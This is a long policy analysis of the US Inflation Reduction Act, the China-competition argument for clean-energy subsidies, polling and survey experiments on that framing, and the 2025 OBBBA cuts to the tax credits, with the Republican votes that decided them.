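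The two laws differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. The IRA raised taxes on large companies and let the government negotiate some medicine prices, both of which Republicans opposed for other reasons. Democrats had also chosen a procedure that made Republican votes unnecessary, and E&E News' *Manchin* describes a year of negotiations over a party-line bill. A separate bill to subsidise battery factories might have attracted some Republicans. The votes do show that rivalry with China was not persuasive enough to win Republican support for a whole package of climate spending. Sarah Ladislaw had called competitiveness the last subject on which the two parties agreed, and in 2022 that agreement covered chips but not the IRA.

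Biden promoted the two laws differently. When he signed the chips law on 9 August, Biden (2022), in *Remarks by President Biden at Signing of H.R. 4346*, warned that China was trying to move far ahead in advanced chips, said that the Chinese Communist Party had lobbied American businesses against the bill, and thanked several Republicans by name. At the IRA signing a week later, he did not mention China. He talked about medicine prices, household savings, the climate and products "made in America", and complained that every Republican in Congress had voted no. His administration used the rivalry to promote climate policy on other occasions, but at the signing it presented the industrial side of the law as a source of American jobs.

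### Projected emissions and factory investment

Supporters said the law would help cut American greenhouse-gas emissions by about 40 percent by 2030, a figure that even small local papers repeated. Stinson, for example, reported it in West Virginia's Pendleton Times without giving the starting year. Most models measured the cut from 2005 levels, and emissions were already well below those levels by 2022.

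The law's projected effect is the difference between emissions with it and without it. In 2022 the Rhodium Group, a research firm, projected that emissions in 2030 would be 32 to 42 percent below 2005 levels with the law and 24 to 35 percent below without it. In *Science* in 2023, Bistline and colleagues compared nine models, which projected reductions of 33 to 40 percent with the law and 25 to 31 percent without it. The average difference was about nine percentage points, or 600 million tonnes a year, roughly one percent of the world's greenhouse-gas emissions. That would have been a large effect for a single law, but it was less than a quarter of the 40 percent that supporters advertised. Congress cut many of the credits in 2025, so emissions in 2030 will not show whether the models were right.

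Actual spending on American clean-technology factories rose to about $89 billion in the two years to June 2024, from about $22 billion in the two years before, according to the Clean Investment Monitor, a database run by the Rhodium Group and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Most of it went to batteries and electric vehicles. The IRA did not cause the whole increase, because some companies had made their plans earlier. Ford and the South Korean company SK, for instance, announced battery plants in Kentucky and Tennessee in September 2021, eleven months before the law. But section 45X made such plants far more profitable, and spending probably would not have quadrupled without it.

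The emissions projections depend mostly on how much clean power and how many electric vehicles Americans would use, while the investment figures depend mostly on how much equipment they would make. If the United States had imported all its panels and batteries, it might have cut emissions just as far without building any factories.

### How sourcing rules can slow clean technology

The car credit lowers emissions by making electric cars cheaper, but the sourcing rules deny the credit to cars with batteries from China, which makes most batteries. Manufacturers then have to find other suppliers, often at a higher cost, or sell their cars without the credit.

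The ban on components from foreign entities of concern took effect on 1 January 2024, and the Congressional Research Service counted the models that still qualified.

| | End of 2023 | January 2024 | Late August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit ($7,500) | 27 | 18 | 26 |
| Half credit ($3,750) | 16 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 43 | 27 | 46 |

More than a third of the eligible models lost the credit at once, but eight months later slightly more models qualified than before the ban. Other rules changed at the same time, so the ban may not explain the whole drop, and a count of models does not measure how many cars people bought. Still, manufacturers, who had known since August 2022 that the ban was coming, seem to have adapted faster than critics of the rules might have feared.

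The ban on minerals, due a year later, was potentially harder to meet because it extended to mining and refining. Electric-car makers asked to use a small share of minerals from banned suppliers. The tax authorities refused, but agreed that manufacturers would not have to report the origin of certain hard-to-trace materials until the end of 2026, including the graphite in battery anodes. China produces most of the world's graphite.

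Many drivers could avoid the rules by leasing. The foreign-entity ban did not apply to section 45W, the credit for commercial vehicles, so a leasing company could claim that credit on a car with a Chinese battery and pass the saving on to the driver. This weakened the effort to move supply chains away from China, but it limited how much the rules slowed the adoption of electric cars.

If losing the credit leads a buyer to choose a petrol car, emissions rise for as long as that car is on the road. They don't rise if the buyer leases the electric car or buys it at full price, and a full-price purchase also saves the government $7,500. The sourcing rules therefore probably raise emissions less than one would expect from the number of disqualified models, though the effect would grow if the quotas rose faster than suppliers outside China could expand.

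Clean power suffered less from this problem because most owners could ignore the domestic-content bonus and buy the cheapest panels. Cities and cooperatives had less choice because of the cash-payment rule. A cooperative that began a solar farm in 2026 could lose its whole payment if it used Chinese equipment, even if American equipment would have made the project 20 percent more expensive to build. The rule would probably have delayed or stopped some of these projects.

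The IRA probably cut emissions somewhat less per dollar than an identical law without sourcing rules would have. But such a law might have lost Manchin's vote, and then there would have been no credits at all. If his support depended on the rules, a slower start for some electric cars was a small loss compared with the nine percentage points that the models projected.

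## Whether the China argument changes public opinion: polls and survey experiments

The China argument won no Republican votes for the IRA in Congress, but politicians also aimed it at voters. Its effect on them is harder to measure because it could make them more hostile to China, more willing to subsidise American factories, or more willing to accept policies that cut emissions. One of these changes does not guarantee the others. A voter who becomes more afraid of China may want a larger navy but still oppose solar farms. The argument may also bring the two parties closer together, but that would help the climate only if Republicans came to support clean energy without Democrats losing interest.

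### What polls and experiments can show

A poll might find that 70 percent of respondents favour American-made solar panels, but it would not show whether talk of China was the reason. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into groups, give each group a different text and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in party, age and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the text caused the difference.

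Small effects require large groups. For a yes/no question on which opinion is split about evenly, with n people in each of two groups, the smallest effect that a study can reliably detect is about

2.8 × √(0.5 / n).

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84, the margin needed for a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect. The formula gives about 6 percentage points with 1,000 people per group and about 15 with 165, so a study of the smaller size could easily miss a change large enough to swing most elections.

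It is even harder to show that a message affects Republicans and Democrats differently. With 500 members of each party in each group, the two effects would have to differ by about 12 points for an experiment to detect the difference reliably.

### What the polls asked, and who paid

Most polls that connect clean energy with China come from groups that want a particular policy. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, wants Democrats to campaign on clean energy and has polled on China with the firm Impact Research since 2023. *America's Will to Win* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2023) reports the first results, and *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (Sagatelova and Guha, 2026) reports the latest. The Rainey Center, a policy group with a right-of-centre pollster, surveyed Americans in early 2025 while Congress was deciding what to do with clean energy tax credits. *Voters Support An “America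 First” Approach To Clean Energy Tax Credits* (Sandagata, 2025) covers its March poll. In January 2026 First Solar, an American panel manufacturer, commissioned a poll of Republican-leaning voters from the firm of Tony Fabrizio, Trump's chief campaign pollster. *Trump pollster finds MAGA voters like solar energy* (Axios, 2026) reports the results.

| Poll | Sample | Question, in short | Answers |
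|---|---|---|---|
| Sagatelova and Becker | 800 likely voters, July 2023 | Can America challenge China's lead in clean energy, and should it keep trying? | 72% yes |
| Sandagata | 1,400 Americans, March 2025 | Keep clean-energy tax credits, limit them to American companies, or end them? | 24% keep, 21% limit, 16% end, 39% unsure |
| Axios | 800 Republican-leaning voters, January 2026 | Do you favour large solar plants? | 51% yes |
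| Axios | Same poll | What if the panels are American, with American materials and no ties to China? | 70% yes |
| Sagatelova and Guha | 1,000 registered voters, May 2026 | Should America work with China where interests align, or try to stop it at every turn? | 69% work with China |

The rise from 51 to 70 percent in the First Solar poll is weaker evidence for the China argument than it looks, because the second question added American factories, American materials and the absence of Chinese ties all at once. Someone who cares only about American jobs would give the same answer as someone who fears Beijing. In the same poll, almost as many people (68 percent) agreed that the country needed all forms of electricity generation, including large solar plants, to bring down costs.

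The Rainey Center's title overstates its figures. Only 21 percent wanted to limit the credits to American companies, fewer than wanted to leave them unchanged, and almost two in five were unsure. Agreement was clearer on a separate question, where 60 percent of Republicans and 60 percent of Democrats supported credits for American companies that manufacture clean technology. Only 35 percent of all voters supported the same credits for foreign companies manufacturing in the United States. But the questions contrasted American companies with foreign ones in general, so limiting the credits to American companies would exclude a South Korean battery maker in Georgia as well as a Chinese one. According to Sandagata, even restricting the electric-car credit to American-owned, American-made cars did not make it acceptable to Republican voters.

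In Third Way's 2023 poll, about 80 percent of voters wanted manufacturing brought back to the United States, and 54 percent were interested in the climate benefits of clean energy. Those figures suggest that manufacturing is an easier argument for clean energy than climate, but not that mentioning China makes the argument stronger. Respondents could agree that America should keep trying to win without considering the cost, because the question didn't mention one. Third Way nevertheless turned its research into campaign advice. *How to Talk About Clean Energy and China in 2024* gives politicians a script about reducing Chinese influence, with a blank for whatever they have done to protect American interests.

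Hostility to China seems to have declined since then. In 2023 more than a third of Third Way's respondents called China an enemy, and fewer did in 2026. Sagatelova and Guha write that support for working with China where interests align had more than doubled in three years. But their 2023 figure is for people who "said something similar", so the wording may have changed, and few people would choose to oppose another country "at every turn". If the decline is real, a case for clean energy that depends on fear of China is weaker than it was when the IRA passed.

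Arguments about household bills seem to do at least as well. The Rainey Center's *Americans Back Keeping Trump Tax Cuts and Boosting U.S. Energy Dominance* (2025) found that in May 2025 voters preferred keeping the credits to ending them by 46 percent to 15 when the reason given for keeping them was to prevent higher electricity bills. Climate Power (2025), an advocacy group, concluded from its own survey that Democrats' strong arguments were about cost and reliability, while national security gave them an opening to attack Republicans on a favourite Republican theme.

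Supporters of cooperation have commissioned polls too. In December 2020 the Asia Society Policy Institute and the progressive pollster Data for Progress asked likely voters about working with China on climate change. The institute's *Understanding American Voter Attitudes Toward U.S.-China Climate Cooperation* presents renewed cooperation as a likely part of Biden's climate agenda and says he needs voters' support to carry it out. Because the poll was designed around cooperation, it cannot show how a message about competition would have affected voters' opinions.

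Polls from organisations with less at stake help show where opinion stood before the IRA. *Republicans and Democrats Split on China Policy* (Kafura and Smeltz, 2021) found that most Americans already saw relations with China mainly as competition or conflict, and that Republicans viewed China more negatively than Democrats did. *Public Support for International Climate Action, March 2021* (Center for Climate Change Communication, 2021) found that 61 percent of registered voters, but only 36 percent of conservative Republicans, wanted the United States to cut emissions whatever other countries did. Only 14 percent of Republicans opposed cutting American emissions at all, which leaves a large group that a new argument might persuade.

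### Threats from China and agreement between the parties

In 2019 the political scientist Rachel Myrick tested whether warnings about foreign threats bring Americans together. She found that attitudes divided further along party lines when the warning came from the Trump administration. Other researchers repeated the test with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans in September 2023, when Biden was also warning about China. One group read nothing. The other three read that the risk of conflict with China was at its highest since the Cold War, that China was building up its armed forces and stealing technology, and that it used subsidies to give its companies an advantage. One group's warning came from the Biden administration, another's from the Trump administration and the third's from nonpartisan experts.

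Respondents then rated four policies: more military spending, less scientific exchange with China, less trade with China, and financial support for American companies in strategic industries. The warning raised support for all four in both parties, whichever of the three messengers gave it, although some of the 24 estimates were not statistically significant on their own. So warning about China can make subsidies for strategic industries at least slightly more popular, but the researchers did not ask about clean energy.

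Democrats and Republicans moved in parallel, so the gap between them stayed about the same. Only one of twelve comparisons showed a statistically significant change in the gap. Biden's warning brought the parties 0.24 points closer on scientific exchange, on a five-point scale, but one such result in twelve could easily be chance. Democrats and Republicans also didn't come to like each other more. A 2024 experiment by Schwartz and Tierney did reduce dislike between the parties, using a more vivid warning and telling participants that leaders of both parties agreed about the danger.

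The party label weakened support for the IRA but not for warnings about China. In an experiment with 1,760 Americans, some respondents read a neutral description of the law's climate provisions. Others read that President Biden had signed it and that environmental groups, labour advocates and Democratic leaders had led the effort. Republicans and independents who read the Democratic version supported the law less. Partisans seem to accept a message from the other side when they already believe it, as most Americans do about China, but not when it concerns a law their own leaders oppose. Promoting a climate law as competition with China therefore requires voters to treat it as a China policy and overlook the party behind it. Neither experiment tested a climate law presented with both the China argument and a party label.

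Gainous and Merry (2022), in *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, came closer to connecting security with climate policy. They suspected that earlier studies had inconsistent results because "national security" meant different things, so they separated it into global instability, local threats and dependence on foreign energy. Energy dependence had the strongest effect on climate opinion, making Republicans' views more favourable and Democrats' less so.

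Those results would bring the parties closer together, partly by making Democrats less supportive. Whether that helps the climate depends on how many people in each party change their minds, and whether the Democrats who lose some enthusiasm would stop supporting the policy altogether. Gainous and Merry recommend tailoring the message to the audience, which a candidate can do in a local advertisement but not easily in a presidential speech that both parties hear.

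### Energy security in Europe

The largest experiment also found that changing the argument won some supporters and lost others. Lindahl, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions*, surveyed 12,325 people in Germany, Spain, France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. Half read a short text about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, energy shortages and the need to secure future supplies. The rest read about floods, droughts, food shortages and the need to avoid further climate change. Both groups then rated the same three European Union proposals from 1 to 7: nearly doubling the share of renewable energy, improving energy efficiency, and setting a minimum tax on energy for heating and transport.

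Average support was 4.79 after the energy-security text and 4.76 after the climate text. Each group had more than 5,600 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of less than a tenth of a point, so the experiment is unlikely to have missed a practically important average effect.

Different groups of respondents reacted in opposite ways, which the average does not show. Respondents had ranked recent crises by how much each had changed the way they looked at their future. The table groups respondents by the crisis they ranked first and shows how much higher or lower each group's support was with the energy-security text than with the climate text.

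| Crisis ranked first | Share of respondents | Difference with the energy-security text |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | 24% | −0.24 |
| Energy | 17% | −0.09 |
| Health | 17% | 0.00 |
| Immigration | 20% | +0.17 |
| Economy | 21% | +0.32 |

Weighting each difference by the group's share gives an overall gain of about 0.03 points. The losses among people worried about the climate almost cancelled out the gains among people worried about the economy or immigration. (The small loss in the energy group could be chance.)

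A politician who needs a majority might still gain from the security argument, even though it hardly changes average support. People who put the climate first gave the proposals an average of 5.56 after the climate text, so most would probably remain in favour if they lost a quarter of a point. People worried about the economy started lower, and a rise of a third of a point could move some of them from opposition to support.

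The threat in that experiment was Russia, however, which affects how far the result applies to China. A European worried about Russian gas supplies can welcome cheap Chinese solar panels as a way to use less gas, but in an argument about China the same panels are the problem.

Brügge (2026), in *Opportunity or constraint for viable climate policy?*, asked 3,407 Germans about a policy closer to America's, "green protectionism", which combines subsidies for domestic clean technology with barriers to imports. Telling them that it could give the country more control over energy supply chains did not change average support. An exploratory analysis suggested that this information raised support only among people who also expected an economic benefit. Telling respondents that the policy could delay climate action consistently reduced support, particularly on the left.

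These results come from a conference abstract, and German voters may differ from American ones. But they point to a weakness in the rivalry argument that the polls didn't test, since none of the pollsters' questions in the table above mentioned that excluding Chinese suppliers could slow the switch to clean energy. Once opponents bring up that delay, the policy may lose some of the strongest supporters of climate action. Lindahl and colleagues cite a more encouraging Finnish study from 2025, in which an appeal to energy independence made climate policies marginally more acceptable.

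### How Chinese respondents reacted to the contest

Only Liu and Kuang (2024), in *Climate race or collaboration?*, directly compared a story of rivalry between the United States and China with one of cooperation. They recruited 331 people in China in August 2022 and showed each of them one of two news articles about the 2021 UN climate conference. A former journalist wrote both articles, using the same opening and official statements. One version described a "climate change war", called climate change a bargaining chip and focused on who was winning. The other described what the two governments planned to do, separately and together.

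According to Liu and Kuang's model, seeing climate politics as strategy raised readers' nationalism by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale and their anxiety by 1.6 points on a ten-point scale. It had no clear overall effect on trust in the government. People with stronger nationalist feelings said they were more likely to take part in climate activities, such as handing out information. Liu and Kuang conclude that appeals to national pride could increase support for climate action.

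That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Liu and Kuang randomly assigned the articles but not nationalism, so the link between nationalism and climate activity is only a correlation. People who felt confident about politics scored higher on both, and political engagement could explain much of the pattern. The effect on nationalism is also small, at about 0.2 standard deviations, while a direct comparison of two groups this size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.3 or more. Most participants were urban graduates, and the researchers did not register their hypotheses in advance. They measured support for climate action by asking about voluntary activities, which are easier to support than a tax.

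*China's global leadership aspirations and domestic support for climate policy* (2025) reports an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 4,788 people in China. Respondents judged policy packages whose features varied at random, a method called conjoint analysis that lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters. Reading about China's ambition to lead the world on climate did not increase support for a carbon tax, and in some scenarios reduced it. Wanting to lead is different from wanting to beat the United States, so this result doesn't refute Liu and Kuang, but it suggests that patriotic feeling doesn't always make people more willing to pay.

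### The test that is missing

In a review of research on public opinion and the energy transition, Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley (2023) listed international competitiveness and green industrial policy among the subjects that needed more work. The most important gap is still that no published experiment appears to have justified the same clean-energy subsidy to some Americans by competition with China and to others by climate change, then compared how Democrats and Republicans responded.

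| Outcome | Closest evidence | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility to China | The 2023 warnings about China in the United States | Whether messages about clean energy have the same effect |
| Support for clean-energy subsidies | Brügge's experiment in Germany | An explicit appeal to beat China, in the United States |
| Support for climate policy | The European experiment by Lindahl and colleagues and the Chinese carbon-tax experiment | Rivalry with China as the reason, in the United States |
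| Agreement between the parties | The 2023 warnings and the experiment by Gainous and Merry | Agreement on clean-energy subsidies |

The available experiments suggest that the China argument is unlikely to increase overall support by much. They don't rule out a smaller effect, in which some Republicans accept a subsidy they would otherwise reject and most Democrats tolerate the argument for it. That effect could matter more in Congress. Voters might also respond more to hearing the argument for years, or to a new factory nearby, than to reading a paragraph in a survey.

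*Green Industrial Policy and Public Opinion*, by Mause, Dietz and Dotzauer, describes a planned experiment that would fill part of the gap. The researchers plan to tell 9,000 people in France, Germany and the United States about subsidies for green industries, justifying them by the economy, climate change, technological leadership or geopolitics. They will also vary whether the government borrows the money or takes it from other parts of the budget, so that respondents have to consider the cost. The abstract gives no results yet. If the sample is divided equally, each justification will reach at most about 750 Americans, enough to detect an overall effect of about 7 points on a yes/no question. If those Americans are split evenly between Democrats and Republicans, a justification would have to change the gap between the parties by about 14 points for the experiment to detect it reliably.

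## The 2025 cuts to US clean-energy tax credits

President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (OBBBA) on 4 July 2025, less than three years after the IRA became law. The act ended or shortened many of the IRA's clean-energy tax credits. It also extended Trump's 2017 tax cuts and cut Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, so no member of Congress voted on clean energy alone.

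The IRA's designers had expected it to be harder to undo. They counted on the law creating supporters who would defend it, a form of policy feedback. Ben Beachy, who joined the White House climate office in 2023, told The New Republic that climate investment was supposed to bring economic benefits, which would then win votes for more climate investment. By May 2025, companies had announced $642 billion of clean-energy investment in Republican House districts and $187 billion in Democratic ones. Competition with China gave the Republicans representing those districts another reason to defend the credits.

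### What ended and what survived

Congress cut the clean-energy tax credits but did not fully repeal them. The Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) covers the changes for power plants and factories. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Assessing the Energy Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, a set of essays by Columbia University scholars, covers most of the other changes.

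| Credit | Under the IRA | Under the OBBBA |
|---|---|---|
| New, used and leased electric cars | Until the end of 2032 | Ended on 30 September 2025 |
| Home solar panels and efficiency | Into the 2030s | Ended after 2025 |
| Wind and solar power | At least until 2032 | Construction begun by 4 July 2026, or in service by the end of 2027 |
| New nuclear, geothermal and grid batteries | At least until 2032 | Full credit if construction begins by 2033 |
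| Hydrogen | Construction begun by the end of 2032 | Construction begun by the end of 2027 |
| Carbon capture | Lower rate if used to extract oil | Same rate for oil extraction as for permanent storage |
| Biofuels | Until the end of 2027 | Extended to the end of 2029 |
| Making battery and solar parts | Phased out from 2030 to 2032 | Same dates |
| Making wind parts | Phased out from 2030 to 2032 | Ends after 2027 |
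| Processing critical minerals | No end date | Phased out from 2031 |

A developer who starts building a wind or solar farm in October 2026 has little more than a year to get it running to qualify for the tax credits. Farms begun before 2025 keep older credits that the IRA had extended. Their owners can claim these credits only once the farm produces electricity, so claims will continue for years.

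Battery and solar manufacturers kept their credit rates, but the law limits their ability to claim both a credit for a part and another for the product that contains it. Congress's tax estimators expect the changes to the manufacturing credit to save a total of $48.8 billion by 2033, about half of what they once estimated full repeal would save. The law also created a credit worth 2.5 percent of production costs for companies that mine metallurgical coal, which steelmakers use.

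### Stricter rules on Chinese ownership and supplies

Congress ended the electric-car credit, the only major IRA credit with a strict foreign-entity rule, but applied much broader rules to most of the credits that remained. A company can now lose a credit because of its owners or its suppliers.

The OBBBA's restrictions cover private Chinese companies, some of which the 2024 rules for cars had allowed. A company cannot claim a credit if Chinese citizens or companies control it, if one Chinese company owns at least 25 percent of it, if several together own 40 percent, or if they have supplied 15 percent of its debt. A licence that gives a Chinese partner effective control over production can also disqualify it. A Chinese-owned battery plant in Michigan could have earned $45 per kilowatt-hour under the IRA but would now get no credit. The same limits apply to Russia, North Korea and Iran.

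The supply rule depends on how much of a project's equipment comes from companies outside those limits. If C is the total cost of the manufactured products and F is the part paid for products from barred companies, the qualifying share is

(C − F) / C.

To qualify for the credit, a large grid battery begun in 2026 must get at least 55 percent of its equipment, by cost, from companies that are not barred. The minimum rises to 75 percent for batteries begun after 2029. For solar farms begun in 2026, it is only 40 percent. The rules for carbon capture are the easiest to meet because, as the Center on Global Energy Policy notes, they cover only the company that claims the credit, not its suppliers.

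### The letters and the votes

In March, 21 House Republicans (2025) asked Jason Smith, chairman of the House committee that writes tax law, to change the energy credits only in a "targeted and pragmatic fashion". They wrote that repeal would raise electricity bills and disrupt projects that companies had planned around ten-year credits, and they presented the credits as part of Trump's programme of "energy dominance". Republican senators Lisa Murkowski, John Curtis, Thom Tillis and Jerry Moran (2025) made much the same case in April. Neither letter mentioned China, although the senators referred to secure supply chains and to America's position as a "global energy leader".

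On 1 May, 38 House Republicans (2025) called for full repeal of the credits, mostly because of the cost, which they put at about $1 trillion over ten years, and the harm they said wind and solar did to the grid. They also brought up China, saying the subsidies would make America dependent on hostile regimes.

A week later, a dozen defenders of the credits cited China in arguing for them. In a letter quoted in *Republican US lawmakers voice support for IRA energy tax credits* (Gardner, 2025), they warned that China was expanding its energy capabilities "to fuel its geopolitical ambitions" and called the credits vital in a global energy race. But they also said that phasing them out would be "not unreasonable".

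By 14 May, the number of House members still defending the credits had fallen to 14. They published a joint statement that day, *Kiggans and Colleagues Issue Joint Statement on Clean Energy Tax Credit Reform* (Office of Jen Kiggans, 2025). The last letter, which House Republicans (2025) sent to Senate leaders on 6 June, had 13 signatories, according to *13 House Republicans urge Senate to save green credits* (Brugger, 2025).

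| Date in 2025 | Signatories | Request | Argument about China | Voted for the final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 21 representatives | Targeted changes only | None | 21 |
| 9 April | 4 senators | No full-scale repeal | None | 3 |
| 1 May | 38 representatives | Full repeal | Clean energy creates dependence | 37 |
| 8 May | 12 representatives | Keep credits for power, with a phase-out | Credits help America compete | At least 11 |
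| 14 May | 14 representatives | Longer deadlines, looser foreign-entity rules | Strict rules weaken America against China | 14 |
| 6 June | 13 representatives | The same | The same | 12 |

The final House vote on 3 July was 218 to 214, according to the Clerk of the House. The two Republicans who voted no were Brian Fitzpatrick, who had signed the June letter, and Thomas Massie, who had signed the call for full repeal, according to pv magazine. Fitzpatrick objected mainly to the Medicaid cuts and Massie to the deficit. In the Senate, Tillis, Susan Collins and Rand Paul voted no and the bill passed by 51 to 50. Tillis also gave Medicaid as his main reason.

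The defenders had enough votes to stop the bill. In the House, two more Republican no votes would have produced a tie, which defeats a bill. In the Senate, Axios' *Four GOP senators sign letter defending IRA energy credits* (2025) had pointed out in April that four Republican no votes would be enough. Three Republicans voted no, so any one of Murkowski, Curtis or Moran could have defeated the bill by joining them.

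The Republicans who supported the credits had never seriously threatened to vote against the bill. In March, *More Republicans sign on to protect IRA credits* (Siegel and Bikales, 2025) reported that the 21 might oppose a bill without the credits. Two days later one of them, Buddy Carter of Georgia, said "it's not a red line" (Brugger, *Green credits not a hill to die on for supportive Republicans*, 2025). Curtis said of the senators' letter that "there are no demands" (E&E News, *‘Be careful’: GOP enters pivotal moment for IRA tax credits*). Opponents of the credits bargained harder. On 21 May, S&P Global reported, three members of the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hardline conservatives, threatened to vote against the bill unless the credits ended sooner. The next morning the House passed a version with faster cuts, by 215 votes to 214.

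The defenders won some changes. The House version gave developers 60 days to begin construction, and the Senate lengthened this to a year. Senators also removed a proposed tax on wind and solar farms with too much Chinese equipment. Murkowski had pressed for "more reasonable" deadlines that treated all energy sources alike, according to an article reposted by UA, the plumbers' and pipefitters' union.

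### Clean energy as dependence on China

Supporters and opponents of the credits agreed that China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries. The IRA's supporters concluded that America should make its own, while the 38 House Republicans concluded that it should use fewer. They wrote that China "gladly sells us solar panels and electric vehicle components" while adding coal plants at home. Using fewer has a political advantage in a country with plenty of coal and gas, because it needs no subsidy. Three days after signing the cuts into law, Trump took the same view in an executive order titled "Ending Market Distorting Subsidies for Unreliable, Foreign-Controlled Energy Sources".

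The opponents' argument has weaknesses. They compared solar panels with Russian gas, but installed panels keep working after a country loses its supplier, while gas soon runs out. Full repeal would also have ended the credit for making panels and batteries in America, leaving buyers with fewer alternatives to Chinese products. Tom Moerenhout, one of the Columbia scholars, argues that even the partial cuts help China. He expects mines and refineries outside China to be harder to finance with fewer Americans buying electric cars.

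Defenders of the credits had trouble with the China argument too. In May and June they wrote that the planned foreign-entity rules would hurt American competitiveness, "particularly against China", because manufacturers needed time to change suppliers. They were citing competition with China as a reason for Congress to be less strict about Chinese parts, though they may well have been right. Kiggans and her colleague Andrew Garbarino had also introduced their own bill to restrict China's access to the credits.

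Republicans also used the dependence argument against individual factories. *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, a Kleinman Center for Energy Policy paper by the political scientists Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd, describes two Ford battery plants. One, in Michigan, planned 1,700 jobs, and the other, a joint project with a Korean partner in Kentucky, planned 5,000. Most of the Republicans representing the two districts in Congress spoke about the industry mainly to criticise it, partly for China's dominance of the electric-car supply chain. The Michigan plant was an easy target because Ford had licensed its battery technology from CATL, a Chinese company and the world's largest battery maker. Mike Rogers, Michigan's Republican Senate candidate in 2024, attacked the project, while his Democratic opponent, Elissa Slotkin, mostly declined to comment on it.

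### Whether voters noticed the factories

Policy feedback through voters requires people to notice a project and connect it with the politicians whose law helped pay for it. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) tested both in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, using three online surveys of 5,026 Americans in 2024. They used postcodes to work out how far each person lived from the nearest new project, then compared people within the same state, adjusting for local differences such as income and unemployment.

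About 27 percent of Americans said they had seen a new clean-energy project in their community in the past year. The fifth of respondents living closest to new solar and wind projects were 6.6 percentage points more likely to say so than the fifth living farthest away. The difference for factories was 6.3 points, though the statistical evidence was weaker. But people living near the projects were no more likely to consider Biden responsible for clean-energy investment. The researchers could rule out only an effect of more than about 7 points.

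Nationally, 41 percent considered Biden responsible and 8 points more named their governor. Part of the governors' lead may come from the question, which asked about investment "in your state". But governors also commented publicly on a larger share of the 327 factory projects studied than the Biden administration did, by 17 percentage points. Republican governors commented on 59 percent of the projects in their states and never credited Biden. When Biden and his officials commented, they mentioned the bipartisan infrastructure law of 2021 more often than the IRA.

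The 2024 election results fit these findings. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (Miao, Finnegan and Andersson, 2026) compared how voting changed in counties that received private investment because of the IRA and in similar counties that did not. It found no consistent reward or punishment in elections for president, Congress or governor. The working paper has not yet been peer reviewed, but Bergquist and Shepherd also found no gain for Kamala Harris in counties with new clean-energy factories. Miao and her colleagues point out that voters have punished governments for major climate reforms in the past, so avoiding a backlash is a modest success.

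*Deindustrialization, Decarbonization and Climate Investment* (Pike, 2025) also found no general effect, but it estimated a shift of 2 to 3 points towards the Democrats after investment in places that had lost industry and also stood to lose jobs from the move away from fossil fuels. A shift of that size could decide a close election, but a result for one subgroup needs confirmation.

In Michigan, the Ford plant changed a local election in its opponents' favor. Three challengers who campaigned against the incumbents' support for the plant won seats on the Marshall Township board in the August 2024 primary. Most of the plant's future workers had not been hired yet, while residents who disliked the building site could already vote.

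### Why the defenders lost

Party loyalty explains the votes best. Trump wanted the credits gone, and The New Republic suggests that defending Biden's best-known law against him could have lost a Republican the next election. David Spence, a professor at the University of Texas, said in Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA* that the defenders felt pressure to go along with Trump and party leaders. Carter, whose Georgia district had seven IRA-related projects with 4,462 jobs, praised the bill for advancing Trump's "full domestic agenda". Loyalty to Trump alone would have led to full repeal, but the credits that survived roughly fit loyalty to the party. Nuclear power, biofuels and carbon capture, which Republicans had long supported, kept their credits, while wind, solar and electric cars, which they associated with Democrats, lost theirs.

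The need for revenue explains the size of the cuts better than it explains which credits Congress cut. According to the Washington Examiner's *How Chip Roy’s demand for Biden energy law repeal*, budget hawks wanted the savings to help pay for tax cuts. The largest saving did come from an expensive credit: new limits on the investment credit for clean power saved $136.7 billion by 2033. But Congress passed up an estimated $24.9 billion in savings by keeping the credit for existing nuclear plants, and it made the carbon-capture credit $10.9 billion more expensive. Saving money was not an overriding goal, since the Congressional Budget Office expected the act to add $3.4 trillion to deficits over a decade.

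The defenders also wanted other things from the bill. Garbarino fought for a higher limit on deductions for state and local taxes, which mattered to his Long Island constituents. *Moderates promised to protect green credits. They folded* (Brugger and Picon, 2025) reports that he was central to the deal. Don Bacon of Nebraska told The New Republic, for *The 21 Republicans Who Flouted Their Voters’ Wishes on Clean Energy* (2025), that he had to weigh the whole bill and that America needed permanent income-tax rates. A member who values lower taxes more than solar credits can vote for the bill without being a coward, though the magazine uses that word for those who did.

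The tax credits for cars and home solar panels were among the first to end, while companies that make batteries, run reactors or capture carbon kept most of theirs. If public gratitude protected subsidies, the household credits should have lasted longest, because people can easily see money paid directly to them. The survival of the company credits supports Gazmararian and colleagues' suspicion that policy feedback works mainly through organised business interests. They also think Republicans would have faced more pressure to resist the cuts if voters had known what the IRA had done locally.

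Some supporters blame the cuts on a lack of time. By August 2024, companies had delayed or paused 40 percent of the major manufacturing investments announced in the IRA's first year, according to the Financial Times. But wind farms had received federal tax credits since 1992, with short interruptions, and they still lost support sooner than advanced reactors, hardly any of which had been built. Bergquist and Shepherd are sceptical for a different reason. Michigan and Kentucky had spent decades trying to attract carmakers to their sites, and the Kentucky project predated the IRA, so an earlier law would probably not have produced finished factories and grateful workers in time.

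The China argument seems to have affected the conditions on the credits more than their survival. If Congress had put competition with China first, it would probably have protected the credits that build supply chains outside China. It protected those for battery and solar manufacturers, but it gave the previously permanent subsidy for mineral processors an end date, even though China dominates refining. It also ended the car credit, along with its sourcing rules.

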